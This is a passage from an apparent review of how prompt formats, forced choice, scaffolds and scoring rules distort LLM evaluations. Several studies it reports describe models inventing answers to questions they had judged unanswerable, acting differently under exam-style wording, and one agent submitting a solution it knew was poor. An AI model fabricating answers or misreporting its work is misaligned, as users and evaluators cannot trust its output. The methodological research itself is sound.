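Judges may prefer longer answers, so ten people with scientific training rated 960 pairs from three of the models without knowing which answer came from which prompt. They found similar losses, and their ratings of content fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as their ratings of readability and concision. In another check, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in the unconstrained answers and looked for them in the constrained ones, which kept 49.8%. Two unconstrained answers to the same question would also differ, so the ban doesn't account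 for all of the missing claims. Still, answers written without lists had 89% as many words but kept only 58% of the claims.

The models could mostly write a full answer under the ban if they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to fit. Llama 3.1 8B kept 96% of its usual length this way, compared with 49% when the ban came with the question. The figures were 91% and 52% for Mistral, and 59% and 13% for Qwen. This part of the study covered only ten requests and two bans, and it measured length, not quality. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think the models plan a short answer from the start. As evidence, they could predict the length of a reply fairly well from the model's internal activations before it began writing (R² from 0.51 to 0.94). Base versions of the models, which had not been instruction-tuned, showed no consistent loss, so the tuning is the likely cause.

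All seven models are small or some way behind the current frontier, and a thorough answer is not necessarily correct. But the result matters for open-ended tests, where a grader deducts marks for every missing point. The loss may also be easy to overlook. It appeared to be 3.5% when the judge scored each answer separately, as is usual, but 23% when the same judge compared the same model's answers in pairs.

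### Detailed rules for weaker and stronger models

A prompt can also constrain how the model reasons. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) tried three prompts on GSM8K: the question alone, the question with "Let's think step-by-step", and a list of rules. In the rules, Khan told the model to be "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, to avoid outside common sense, and to show every step.

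| Model | Problems | Question alone | Step by step | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan calls this a "prompting inversion", meaning that the rules help the weaker models and hurt the strongest. The table does not fully support this claim, because the rules beat the plain step-by-step prompt by only two problems for GPT-4o mini and four for GPT-4o, with a single run of each, and chance could easily produce differences that small. The scoring may also have favored the rules, since they told the model to write "Final Answer:" before its result and the scoring program looked for those words first.

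The result for GPT-5 rests on more data, with 79 errors under the rules and 48 under the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5 also made 79 errors when given only the question, so the rules did no harm compared with giving no instructions, but they did not reduce errors as the much shorter step-by-step prompt did.

Khan attributes the errors to excessive literalism. One problem says that Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's one-year-old phone, and under the rules GPT-5 calculated its age as three years instead of two. The explanation is plausible, but the paper is carelessly written in places. The printed working for this problem ends at 15, but the text gives the model's answer as 12. The paper also lists the model as a GPT-5 preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

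Detailed instructions do not reliably help weak models. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) found that a structured prompt for questions about cause and effect mainly lowered smaller models' accuracy on the original questions.

### Answers lost, and form mistaken for substance

Khan's first scoring program took the last number in each reply, so "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" counted as 40. It misread about 15% of cases in a trial run, an error large enough that it would obscure every difference in the table above.

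Tam and colleagues concluded that failures to parse answers were not the main cause of their results. This seems right for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose GSM8K score dropped by 27 points with JSON while parsing failed on 0.13% of its JSON replies. It is probably wrong for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's small model of the time. With the JSON schema, its score fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but parsing failed on 60% of its JSON replies, so most of that drop may have nothing to do with arithmetic. Lee and colleagues had the same problem on MATH, where their program repeatedly missed correct answers inside the markup that the format required. When they had a language model compare the answers instead, the measured drop in scores from the formats shrank.

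Scoring can also err in the other direction by rewarding the form of a reply. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave a single open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks worded as an exam and as an everyday request. (A later section covers whether models recognise such wording as a test.) One task was to repair a short piece of faulty code and return the repair inside a marked block, with no text outside it. A program checked the block and, separately, whether the code contained the expected patterns.

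At the high reasoning setting, exam-style wording raised correct use of the block by 26 percentage points, a difference of five items with 19 in each condition. The share of replies with the right code patterns did not change. The program checked the code without running it, so a working repair written in an unexpected way would have failed. These results suggest that a strict prompt can improve the form of a reply without changing its substance, but they come from one model and very few items.

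The same study shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. When the prompt required exactly three DOIs (the identifiers of published papers), the model met the requirement in 35% of runs at medium reasoning and 25% at high. When the prompt allowed it to express uncertainty instead, it scored 100%, but about three quarters of those replies contained no reference. On arithmetic, exam-style wording made the reasoning about 300 characters longer and raised accuracy by 2 points at medium reasoning and 12 at high, across 50 runs each. It also cut the share of replies that contained only the answer by about 40 points, as expected, since the exam-style prompt asked for the steps.

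### When obeying lowers the score

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) separated task ability from instruction following by asking models for wrong answers. They gave five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the same items under two instructions. Under the ordinary instruction, the models had to choose the correct option, name the true sentiment of a text, or give the answer to a sum. Under the conflicting instruction, they had to choose an incorrect option, name the opposite sentiment, or give twice the answer. The researchers used nine datasets and three wordings of each instruction. They always scored replies against the original right answer, so a model that ignores the conflicting instruction still looks accurate.

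Their main measure leaves out items the model couldn't do in the first place:

failure rate = P(right answer under the conflicting instruction | right answer under the ordinary one)

When the prompt asked for an incorrect option on a set of reading-comprehension questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model almost always picked the correct one, a failure rate of 95.7%. The largest model's rate was 4.2%. On two sets of science questions, the rates fell from 79.8% and 70.6% in the smallest model to 0.5% and 1.4% in the largest. Someone who saw only the replies to this instruction would conclude that the smallest model understood the material and the largest did not.

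This is direct evidence that a score can measure compliance with instructions. Scoring lost no answers on the multiple-choice and sentiment items, because Farajidizaji and Raina read the choice from the probabilities of the permitted answers. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret because the prompt forbade any explanation. The smallest model got only 8.7% of one set right even under the ordinary instruction, so the lack of room to reason may also have affected the scores. On the same set, the 27-billion-parameter model ignored the request to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. The study covers one family of models and can't show whether the small ones disregarded the word "incorrect" or failed to register it.

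Few real tests ask for wrong answers, but many require the model to always answer. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) tested such instructions in 67,221 scored runs of 11 models. The 291 tasks were questions that may have no answer, requests too ambiguous to act on, and draft solutions that may contain errors. For the questions, Kumar added an instruction to choose a letter from A to D and "not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information".

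Kumar was studying threats to shut the model down, and varied the threat and the instruction separately. The threat alone made almost no difference. The instruction alone, paired with a harmless system message, lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 84.4% to 57.5%, GPT-5.4's from 78.1% to 62.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 79.6% to 70.3%. Eight of the 11 models did significantly worse with the instruction alone, or seven by the stricter threshold Kumar used for the threats. The two Claude models changed little.

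Accuracy fell mainly on questions where following the instruction conflicted with answering correctly. When the prompt combined the threat and the instruction, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.7% on unanswerable questions but did not fall on answerable ones. The model invented answers to questions it had identified as unanswerable when that response was allowed.

Kumar, the paper's only author, is an independent researcher who has released the data. The statistics need some caution because the 873 replies per condition come from three runs of the same 291 tasks, which makes them less independent than the statistical tests assume. Some printed p-values are also far too small for the proportions beside them. The largest effects would survive a correction. Kumar credits Anthropic's alignment training for the steadiness of the Claude models, but the experiment doesn't separate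 the training from the many other ways they differ from the other models. When the threat and the instruction were combined, even the Claude models got worse at asking for clarification, by 20 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 14 for Haiku 4.5, though on only 33 tasks.

The larger problem is that the score doesn't distinguish a model that saw nothing wrong from one that saw the problem but followed the prompt. Kumar describes the result as a collapse of metacognition, the ability to know what one doesn't know, but the prompt forbade the only reply that would have counted as correct. In the error-checking tasks, the prompt also told the model that the solution was right, and the scorer then marked agreement as a failure. A tester could separate the two cases by requiring the letter and then letting the model add a remark, such as that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

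## Experiments on forced choice and free response in tests of values and safety

Unlike mathematics tests, tests of opinions and values have no answer key to show when a strict format has distorted the results. A model may agree with a statement when it has to pick an option but stay neutral when it can answer freely, and the two replies alone don't show which is the better guide to how the model tends to behave.

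### The Political Compass Test

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied forced choice with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 political propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no neutral option. The website places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers.

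Röttger and colleagues kept the four options but left out the instruction to choose, and tried ten models of the time. Zephyr (a small open model) and three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth GPT model picked one for a single proposition. A version of Mistral picked an option most often, for 75.8% of the propositions. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that the test could not count. Only 6 were refusals, though 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion. The replies gave arguments for both sides in 63 cases and for one side in 22, but the questionnaire had no way to record these arguments.

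The researchers next tried four prompts that forced a choice, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral version now picked an option every time. The GPT-3.5 models did so for at least 80.6% of propositions, while the two GPT-4 versions hardly ever did under any of the prompts. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped choosing when the prompt added a threat. A chart of models' politics made this way can include only the models that choose an option when pressed, and it places some of them by answers they would almost never give without the pressure.

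Small changes in wording also changed the results. The researchers tested two of the most compliant models with ten slightly different versions of the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored −3.2 on the economic scale and −4.4 on the social scale when told to "state" its opinion, but −1.5 and −1.9, much nearer the centre, when asked how it "perceives" the propositions. That difference is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, so the test did measure something stable, if only roughly.

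When Röttger and colleagues removed the options and asked for open-ended answers, the models' positions changed again. They concluded that tests like this can support claims about a model in a particular use, if the test resembles that use, but not claims about its values in general.

### What a questionnaire picks up

Later researchers disagree about which direction forced choice pushes results, a conflict that Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review in *GYROval*. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers were close to random after correcting for the models' preferences for certain answer letters and positions. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects became stronger when they removed the fixed options. Moore and colleagues found that answers were fairly consistent across formats. All three could be right, since a finding about one set of models and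 questions may not hold for another.

GYROval is a forced-choice test of 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. A model's score is how often it picks the action that reflects a given value, such as personal autonomy over obedience. Didenko and colleagues gave the test to 20 models and varied the topic and the role the model had to play, such as adviser or judge of someone else's behaviour. They also tested 11 of the models with a Russian translation and a different sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. That stability is useful for comparing models, but the study shows only that different versions of a forced-choice test agree with each other.

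The order of the options could also bias the results. Didenko and colleagues could identify the position of the counted answer in 141 items, and it came second in 129 of them. They kept the order fixed, so a model that simply tended to pick the second option would appear to hold the value. An earlier pilot found no large effect of order, but the records don't include which models or how many items it covered.

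There is stronger evidence that questionnaires can measure a habit of answering instead of a trait. Psychologists often include opposite items, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. According to Didenko and colleagues, Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models and compared the results with those of people. The correlation between scores on the two kinds of item was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in models, so a model that agreed with an item tended to agree with its opposite as well.

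Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers to this kind of response bias, compared with 9% to 16% in people. The bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. When every item was worded in the same direction, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha (a standard measure of how well items agree) of 0.85 to 0.96. When the questionnaire balanced items worded in opposite directions, alpha fell towards zero or below. The pattern held for larger models and under changes to the prompt, including reversed scale labels. Consistent answers on an unbalanced questionnaire are therefore little evidence of a stable trait.

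This shows only that these questionnaires mostly measured something other than stable traits, which models may still have. Didenko and colleagues also describe STONIC, a test of 35 open-weight model configurations that compares several ways of asking about values. Across 14 comparisons, the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text replies to concrete situations was 0.04, so the questionnaire answers were almost useless for predicting which values the same model would favour in free text.

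### The case for forcing advice

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, aimed to replace questionnaires with realistic situations but kept a forced choice. They turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team asks whether to admit the fear or hide it. The tested model replies in its own words, and a second model identifies the recommended action. But the prompt limits the reply to two sentences and requires the model to recommend exactly one action.

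The researchers included the forced-choice instruction because, in early trials without it, most models often replied that either option was possible, which left almost nothing to measure. They also found that these noncommittal replies often leaned toward one option, and that a user could bring out this preference by asking again. They therefore treat the instruction as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear recommendation.

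That is a reasonable defence, since people do press chatbots for an answer. However, Taubenfeld and colleagues don't report how often the free replies hedged, or how often the lean in a free reply matched the forced recommendation. Without the second figure, it is hard to know how far to rely on forced answers, including those behind their main result. Each model answered each request 20 times, and ten people also chose between the two actions. Where people split about evenly, a model still gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time on average. Models may hold firm views on questions that divide people. But a model with only a very slight lean, which would have laid out both sides if allowed, could also pick the same action each time it has to choose.

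The lean is not random. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared one reply from each of ten models from different series, and the replies agreed at least 83% of the time on average, even on requests that split people evenly. Forced choice seems to have revealed a tendency the models share, though it may have exaggerated it. On requests where people mostly agreed, some frontier models recommended the opposite of what most people preferred in 15% to 20% of cases. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 advised the manager to admit the fear, while 90% of the human raters preferred to hide it.

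Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the 25 models how far they agreed with the general statements behind the requests. All of them rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the relevant scenarios. The comparison used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so no obvious norm would have dictated the answer. Both tests forced the model to commit to an answer, so the difference between forced and free replies can't explain this conflict. A question about a general tendency and a request for help with a particular problem can bring out different answers even when both require a definite answer.

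### How a scaffold can remove the answer options

A test may also change from forced choice to free response without the tester intending it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found this in an experiment that gave four tests to six models: Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. BBQ measures social bias, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A set of opinion questions measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one test, measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Every item was multiple choice except in this last test. "Measured safety" is the share of replies that the scoring rule counts as desirable.

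Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model could reason and call simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answered. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, looking especially for unsafe, biased or sycophantic content, and the first copy could then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the task into smaller questions, answered them separately and combined the results. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored runs.

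Pooled over models and tests, measured safety was 75.9% with direct prompting, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. The ReAct and critic results were both within two points of direct prompting, a margin Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below direct prompting, or about one extra undesirable reply in every 14.

An invented item in the style of BBQ shows how map-reduce changes the question. A passage describes an old man and a young man in a phone shop, and the model has to choose whether the old man or the young man found the phone hard to use, or answer "can't be determined". Nothing in the passage indicates which man it was, so the last option is correct.

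1. The model receives the whole item, including the options, and writes smaller questions. One might be "Who is more likely to find a phone hard to use?"
2. A separate call to the model, known as a worker, receives that question but not the original item. It now has an open question, with no reminder that "can't be determined" is a possible answer, and it may reply "the old man".
3. A final call receives the original item and its options again, along with the workers' answers, and picks an option. It can still choose correctly, but one of the answers in front of it now points to the stereotype.

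The logs fit this account. In 150 recorded map-reduce runs, Gringras found option labels in 75 of the inputs to the first step and 75 of the inputs to the last step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Some items had no options originally. Multiple-choice items are therefore still multiple choice at the last step, and only the workers' task is open-ended.

To see how much of the loss came from the missing options, Gringras gave every worker those options again, with a note to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 items, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

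| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

The options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The note also changed the workers' instructions, which may explain some of the recovery. Two other comparisons support the explanation. When Gringras asked models to reason at length but kept the item whole, scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning alone doesn't produce the loss. On 50 BBQ items, DeepSeek lost 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 with a LangChain version whose workers could see the original question.

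The pooled fall of 7.3 points also combines very different effects. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points and raised refusal test scores by 8.4. DeepSeek chose a stereotyped answer for 2.7% of the ambiguous BBQ items when prompted directly and for 28.9% with map-reduce. The average sycophancy score hardly changed, but Opus went from resisting the user's view in 49.0% of answers to 32.2%, and Llama 4 went from 11.0% to 29.8%.

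One possible reason is that the models wrote different sub-questions. The sycophancy items describe the user. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for half of the items, and Llama 4 did so for a quarter. Both models agreed with the user much more often when their sub-questions included these details. Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of those cases and 46.0% of the others. However, Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and models may repeat such details mostly on items where the user's views are hardest to ignore.

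The near-zero average for the critic also masks changes. On BBQ passages that contained the answer, the critic scaffold lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only how insistently the prompts asked for a check for bias. The most insistent prompts lowered BBQ scores for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. On passages that contained the answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Insistent prompts to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six models. Asking the models to look for bias thus made them less likely to name anyone, which raises scores on the half of BBQ items where the passage lacks the answer and lowers them on the rest.

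Gringras used Opus to build most of the software for the study, which might have favoured Opus. When Opus is excluded from the results, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on Opus. Some of the loss came from replies that the scoring program could not read. On the multiple-choice tests, Opus lost 14.7 points if such replies count as failures and 10.7 if they don't.

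### The same items with and without options

Gringras ran a separate experiment to measure the effect of the format. Five of the models (all but Gemini) answered 220 items with and without the options. They answered both directly and through another scaffold in which three workers each saw the full question, giving 4,400 replies in total. Two sets of factual questions served as a comparison: MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and a small set about AI systems.

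| Test | With options | Free answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models looked safer on all three safety tests when they answered freely, but they were less accurate on MMLU, presumably because seeing the right answer in a list helps. MMLU items can also become unclear without their options. When Gringras excluded three items whose wording refers to the options, the accuracy gap under direct prompting shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0.

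This table is hard to interpret mainly because Gringras changed the scoring along with the format. A program compared the chosen letter with a key, while another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the free answers using a rubric for each test. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of format. Part of the 19.6-point difference on sycophancy could come from a change in what the models wrote, and part from the judge accepting replies that the key would have marked wrong.

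On BBQ, the ambiguous items, where caution is correct, accounted for only about a fifth of the gap between formats. The items whose passages contained the answer showed a larger difference, from 91.1% to 99.3%. This is some evidence that the gap isn't mainly due to a lenient judge passing any cautious reply, since that would help most on the ambiguous items. But Gringras also took ten BBQ items and told GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek to name a person in a free answer. The judge passed only 12 of these 20 answers, after passing all 20 of the models' ordinary free answers to the same items. The figures are rough, because Gringras picked the items partly by how the models had done on them before, and the judge still accepted some refusals to choose. They still suggest that free answers score well on BBQ partly because they let a model avoid naming anyone.

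Scoring rules changed other results in the study too. An earlier version identified refusals by keywords. Gringras replaced this with a model judge and found that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one case, a fall of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6.

The format experiment can't explain the map-reduce loss, because its scaffold gave every worker the full question. That scaffold made almost no difference. When given options, the models gave 772 desirable answers out of 1,100 both with and without the scaffold. In the free format, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. Splitting a task among several calls is therefore harmless, at least on these items, if each call keeps the whole question. The free format also raised BBQ and TruthfulQA scores, while map-reduce, which hides the options from its workers, lowered them. Models evidently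 respond differently to a standalone open question than to an open fragment whose answer feeds into a later choice.

Forced choice can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request, as Chen, Wu and colleagues found in *When Choices Become Risks* (2026).

### Instructions to clarify and to verify

Companies that build on a model usually add a system prompt, which can change the model's behaviour even when the answer format is open. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They wrote 15 medical, legal and technical requests, 12 of which left out something important. Each model answered every request under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. One prompt gave no special instructions. The other three told the model, respectively,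 to ask for missing details before answering, to propose a plan and wait for approval, and to help the user verify the answer by stating its assumptions, its uncertainty and ways to check.

Two raters scored every transcript from 0 to 2 for clarifying, for letting the user steer, and for helping the user verify. They didn't know which system prompt had produced each transcript. When they disagreed, the lower score counted. The table shows the average scores for helping the user verify on the incomplete requests.

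| Model | No instructions | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the prompt about verifying, Claude got the maximum score on all 12 requests. The prompt had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, and Llama's score was highest without instructions, though its differences could be due to chance. A tester who used no system prompt would therefore have ranked Llama first for helping users verify, while one who used the prompt about verifying would have ranked Claude first by a wide margin. For clarifying, Claude's score rose from 0.25 to 0.67 when the prompt told it to clarify first, and to 1.17 under the prompt about planning. GPT-4o already scored 0.83 without instructions and changed little.

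Each average rests on only 12 transcripts. The raters disagreed so often about borderline cases in the first round that they had to tighten their definitions and score everything again. The prompt asked for the same things that the raters rewarded, so Claude's perfect score partly measures compliance. The zero effect for GPT-4o may depend on how the researchers worded the prompt or ran the model, because the paper includes an illustrative GPT-4o conversation, from outside the blinded test, in which a prompt of this kind does produce a confidence level, assumptions and ways to check the answer.

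The complete requests help to show whether a model clarifies only when necessary or does so out of habit. Claude mostly stopped clarifying when the user had supplied everything, and its average clarifying score over the four prompts fell from 0.58 to 0.25. Its verifying score barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.75, but this is less of a fault because a user may want to check an answer even if the question was complete.

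Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone can't establish how it will behave once a company has built a product with it. They tested three models on 15 requests, which is enough to show that a model's behavior can change in a product, but not how often it does.

### One disposition or several

These results are consistent with two views of what a format does. The first is that a model has a single disposition, which each format distorts in some way, so a tester who corrects for the distortions should get the same answer from every format. The second is that a model has different dispositions for different situations, and the format selects one of them. In that case, no correction would make the formats agree, because they measure different things.

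Some of the effects are plainly distortions. A model that agrees with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" is showing a tendency to agree rather than a personality, and a balanced questionnaire exposes this. Testers can also cancel out a preference for the second option, which doesn't reflect the model's values, by reversing the order in half of the runs.

Hedging fits the second view better. A doctor may give a firm recommendation to a patient who demands one and a list of considerations to a patient who doesn't, and neither answer is a distorted version of the other. Likewise, the forced recommendations that Taubenfeld and colleagues collected and the balanced replies they avoided can both be fair records of what users get, depending on whether the user insists on a recommendation. If so, testers should choose the format that matches the use they care about, as Röttger and colleagues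 advise.

The sycophancy results from Gringras are harder to interpret. Moving from options to free answers raised GPT-5.2's score by 3 points and Opus's by 33, so a single correction for the format would not work for all models. But the order of the five models was similar in both formats, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Two neighbouring pairs changed places, and Llama 4 came last each time. The change at the top is doubtful, because GPT-5.2 led Opus with options on the 70 items in the format experiment, but Opus led on the full set of 500 in the main study, also with options and direct prompting. This pattern could reflect one common tendency that each format shifts by a different amount for each model, or several related tendencies.

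The order of models in GYROval was steady, and two models stayed in one quarter of the Political Compass under every wording. These results count against an extreme form of the second view, in which every format has its own disposition and no test predicts anything beyond itself. To test the two views more directly, a researcher could collect a free answer and a forced choice from the same model on the same item, reverse the options in half of the runs, and have the same people judge which way each reply leans. If the lean of the free answer predicted the choice item by item, the model would probably have one disposition that it expresses more or less firmly. If it didn't, and both kinds of reply stayed the same when repeated, the format would be selecting between two dispositions.

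## Experiments on scaffolds, token budgets and feedback

When a tester gives a model the web shop's server, the result depends on the scaffold, the token budget and the feedback, meaning what the model learns about its answers before the run stops. Tools are a separate condition, but testers often change them together with the scaffold. In some of the best-known comparisons, testers changed two of these conditions at once, so the headline figures are hard to interpret.

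### How the scaffolds work

The usual baseline is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", a simple loop in which the model plans as it goes, writing one command and seeing the output before writing the next. In the web shop example, the model might read the error log, undo one of Tuesday's changes, place a test order, see it fail and try the next change.

In a plan-then-execute scaffold, the model first writes a plan without tools, and a fresh call then carries it out with tools. In a debugging task, for example, the model plans before it has seen the error log. If it wrongly guesses that the database is at fault, the second call starts by investigating the wrong component.

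In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plays three roles. The planner lists the next steps, and the actor carries them out and submits an answer. The rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, in which case the planner revises the list. The rater has no answer key, so its verdict is only the model's assessment of its own work. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) notes that earlier research found this kind of self-correction unreliable.

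METR's Triframe checks possible actions before it takes one. One call to the model suggests a strategy, several parallel calls each propose an action, and several more compare the proposals. The software runs only the action with the highest rating. For the web shop, the proposals might be to restart the server, undo a change or read the log, and a good rating step would choose to read the log before anything on the server changes. Each step takes many more model calls than a step in ReAct.

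### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that have short answers but require web research, file reading or several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 53 questions from the first level and 86 from the harder second level. Each model attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. The table shows the share of correct answers at the second level. The figures in brackets exclude runs that a software defect cut short.

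| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest spread is 28 points, from 55.8% to 83.7% for Opus, but it excludes 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs that were ended by a software defect. Anthropic's web-fetching service had begun to return an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read. If those runs count as failures, the spread is 14 points. The 28-point figure is accurate only if they would have succeeded about as often as the others. They may well not have, because the error arose in runs where the software had already dropped earlier web pages from the context,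 and those were probably long runs on hard questions. The true spread seems most likely to be between 14 and 28 points.

Even that figure doesn't isolate the scaffold, because the tools differed too. ReAct kept the tools of its standard version, including a web browser, while the other two scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's scores in those two differed by only 1 point, or 4 if the defective runs count as failures. Nearly all of Opus's 28-point difference is therefore between ReAct and the other two scaffolds, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the loop from that of the tools. Models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 in the others, but this may be because working through pages in a browser takes more calls than a search.

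For two other models, the scaffold affected scores even when the tools were the same. Haiku scored 20 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with plan-then-execute, while Gemini scored 11 points lower. Haiku may have done better because it writes poor plans, which a rater can send back but an executor has to follow, though Starace did not test this.

Starace had also planned to let the models reason in a scratchpad before each reply, but turned this off to control costs. This could favour the scaffolds with a planning step, since writing a plan lets a model do some of the reasoning it would otherwise have done in the scratchpad. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and every unfinished run used an Anthropic model.

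One registered prediction was that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Without the defective runs, this held among the Anthropic models at the easier level, where the spread was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold at the harder level, where Opus gained the most over ReAct (28 points), followed by Sonnet (22) and Haiku (19). The harder-level pattern does not extend to other companies' models. GPT-5.5 had the best ReAct score of all but gained only 6 points.

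That gain of 6 points may be due to chance. Starace measured the effect of the scaffold as a model's highest score across scaffolds minus its lowest, which can't be negative, so chance alone will produce a gap. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's gap runs from 1.9 to 13.2 points and appears to rule out zero, but a direct comparison of the same two scaffolds gives an interval from −1.6 to 13.2, which includes zero.

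### METR's comparison with commercial products

METR measures most models in the ReAct or Triframe scaffolds, and some people suspect this makes its results too low. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more engineering into Claude Code and Codex, and have tuned them to their own models. Codex is a loop much like ReAct with a better file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start further copies of the model to search code or plan. Both come with long prompts that tell the model, among other things, to keep a to-do list.

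In February 2026, METR compared these products with its own scaffolds by measuring models' time horizons with each. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. METR recalculated the horizons on many bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct did in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe did in 14.5%. Neither scaffold had a clear advantage for Opus 4.5. Triframe did better than Codex for GPT-5 in most samples, but not in enough of them to rule out chance.

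The transcripts suggest that the products had no advantage because they ran without the supervision people usually give them. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a report and an offer of further help, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last item of its four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, would moderately improve the products' performance, so the test does not show that the scaffolds are equal.

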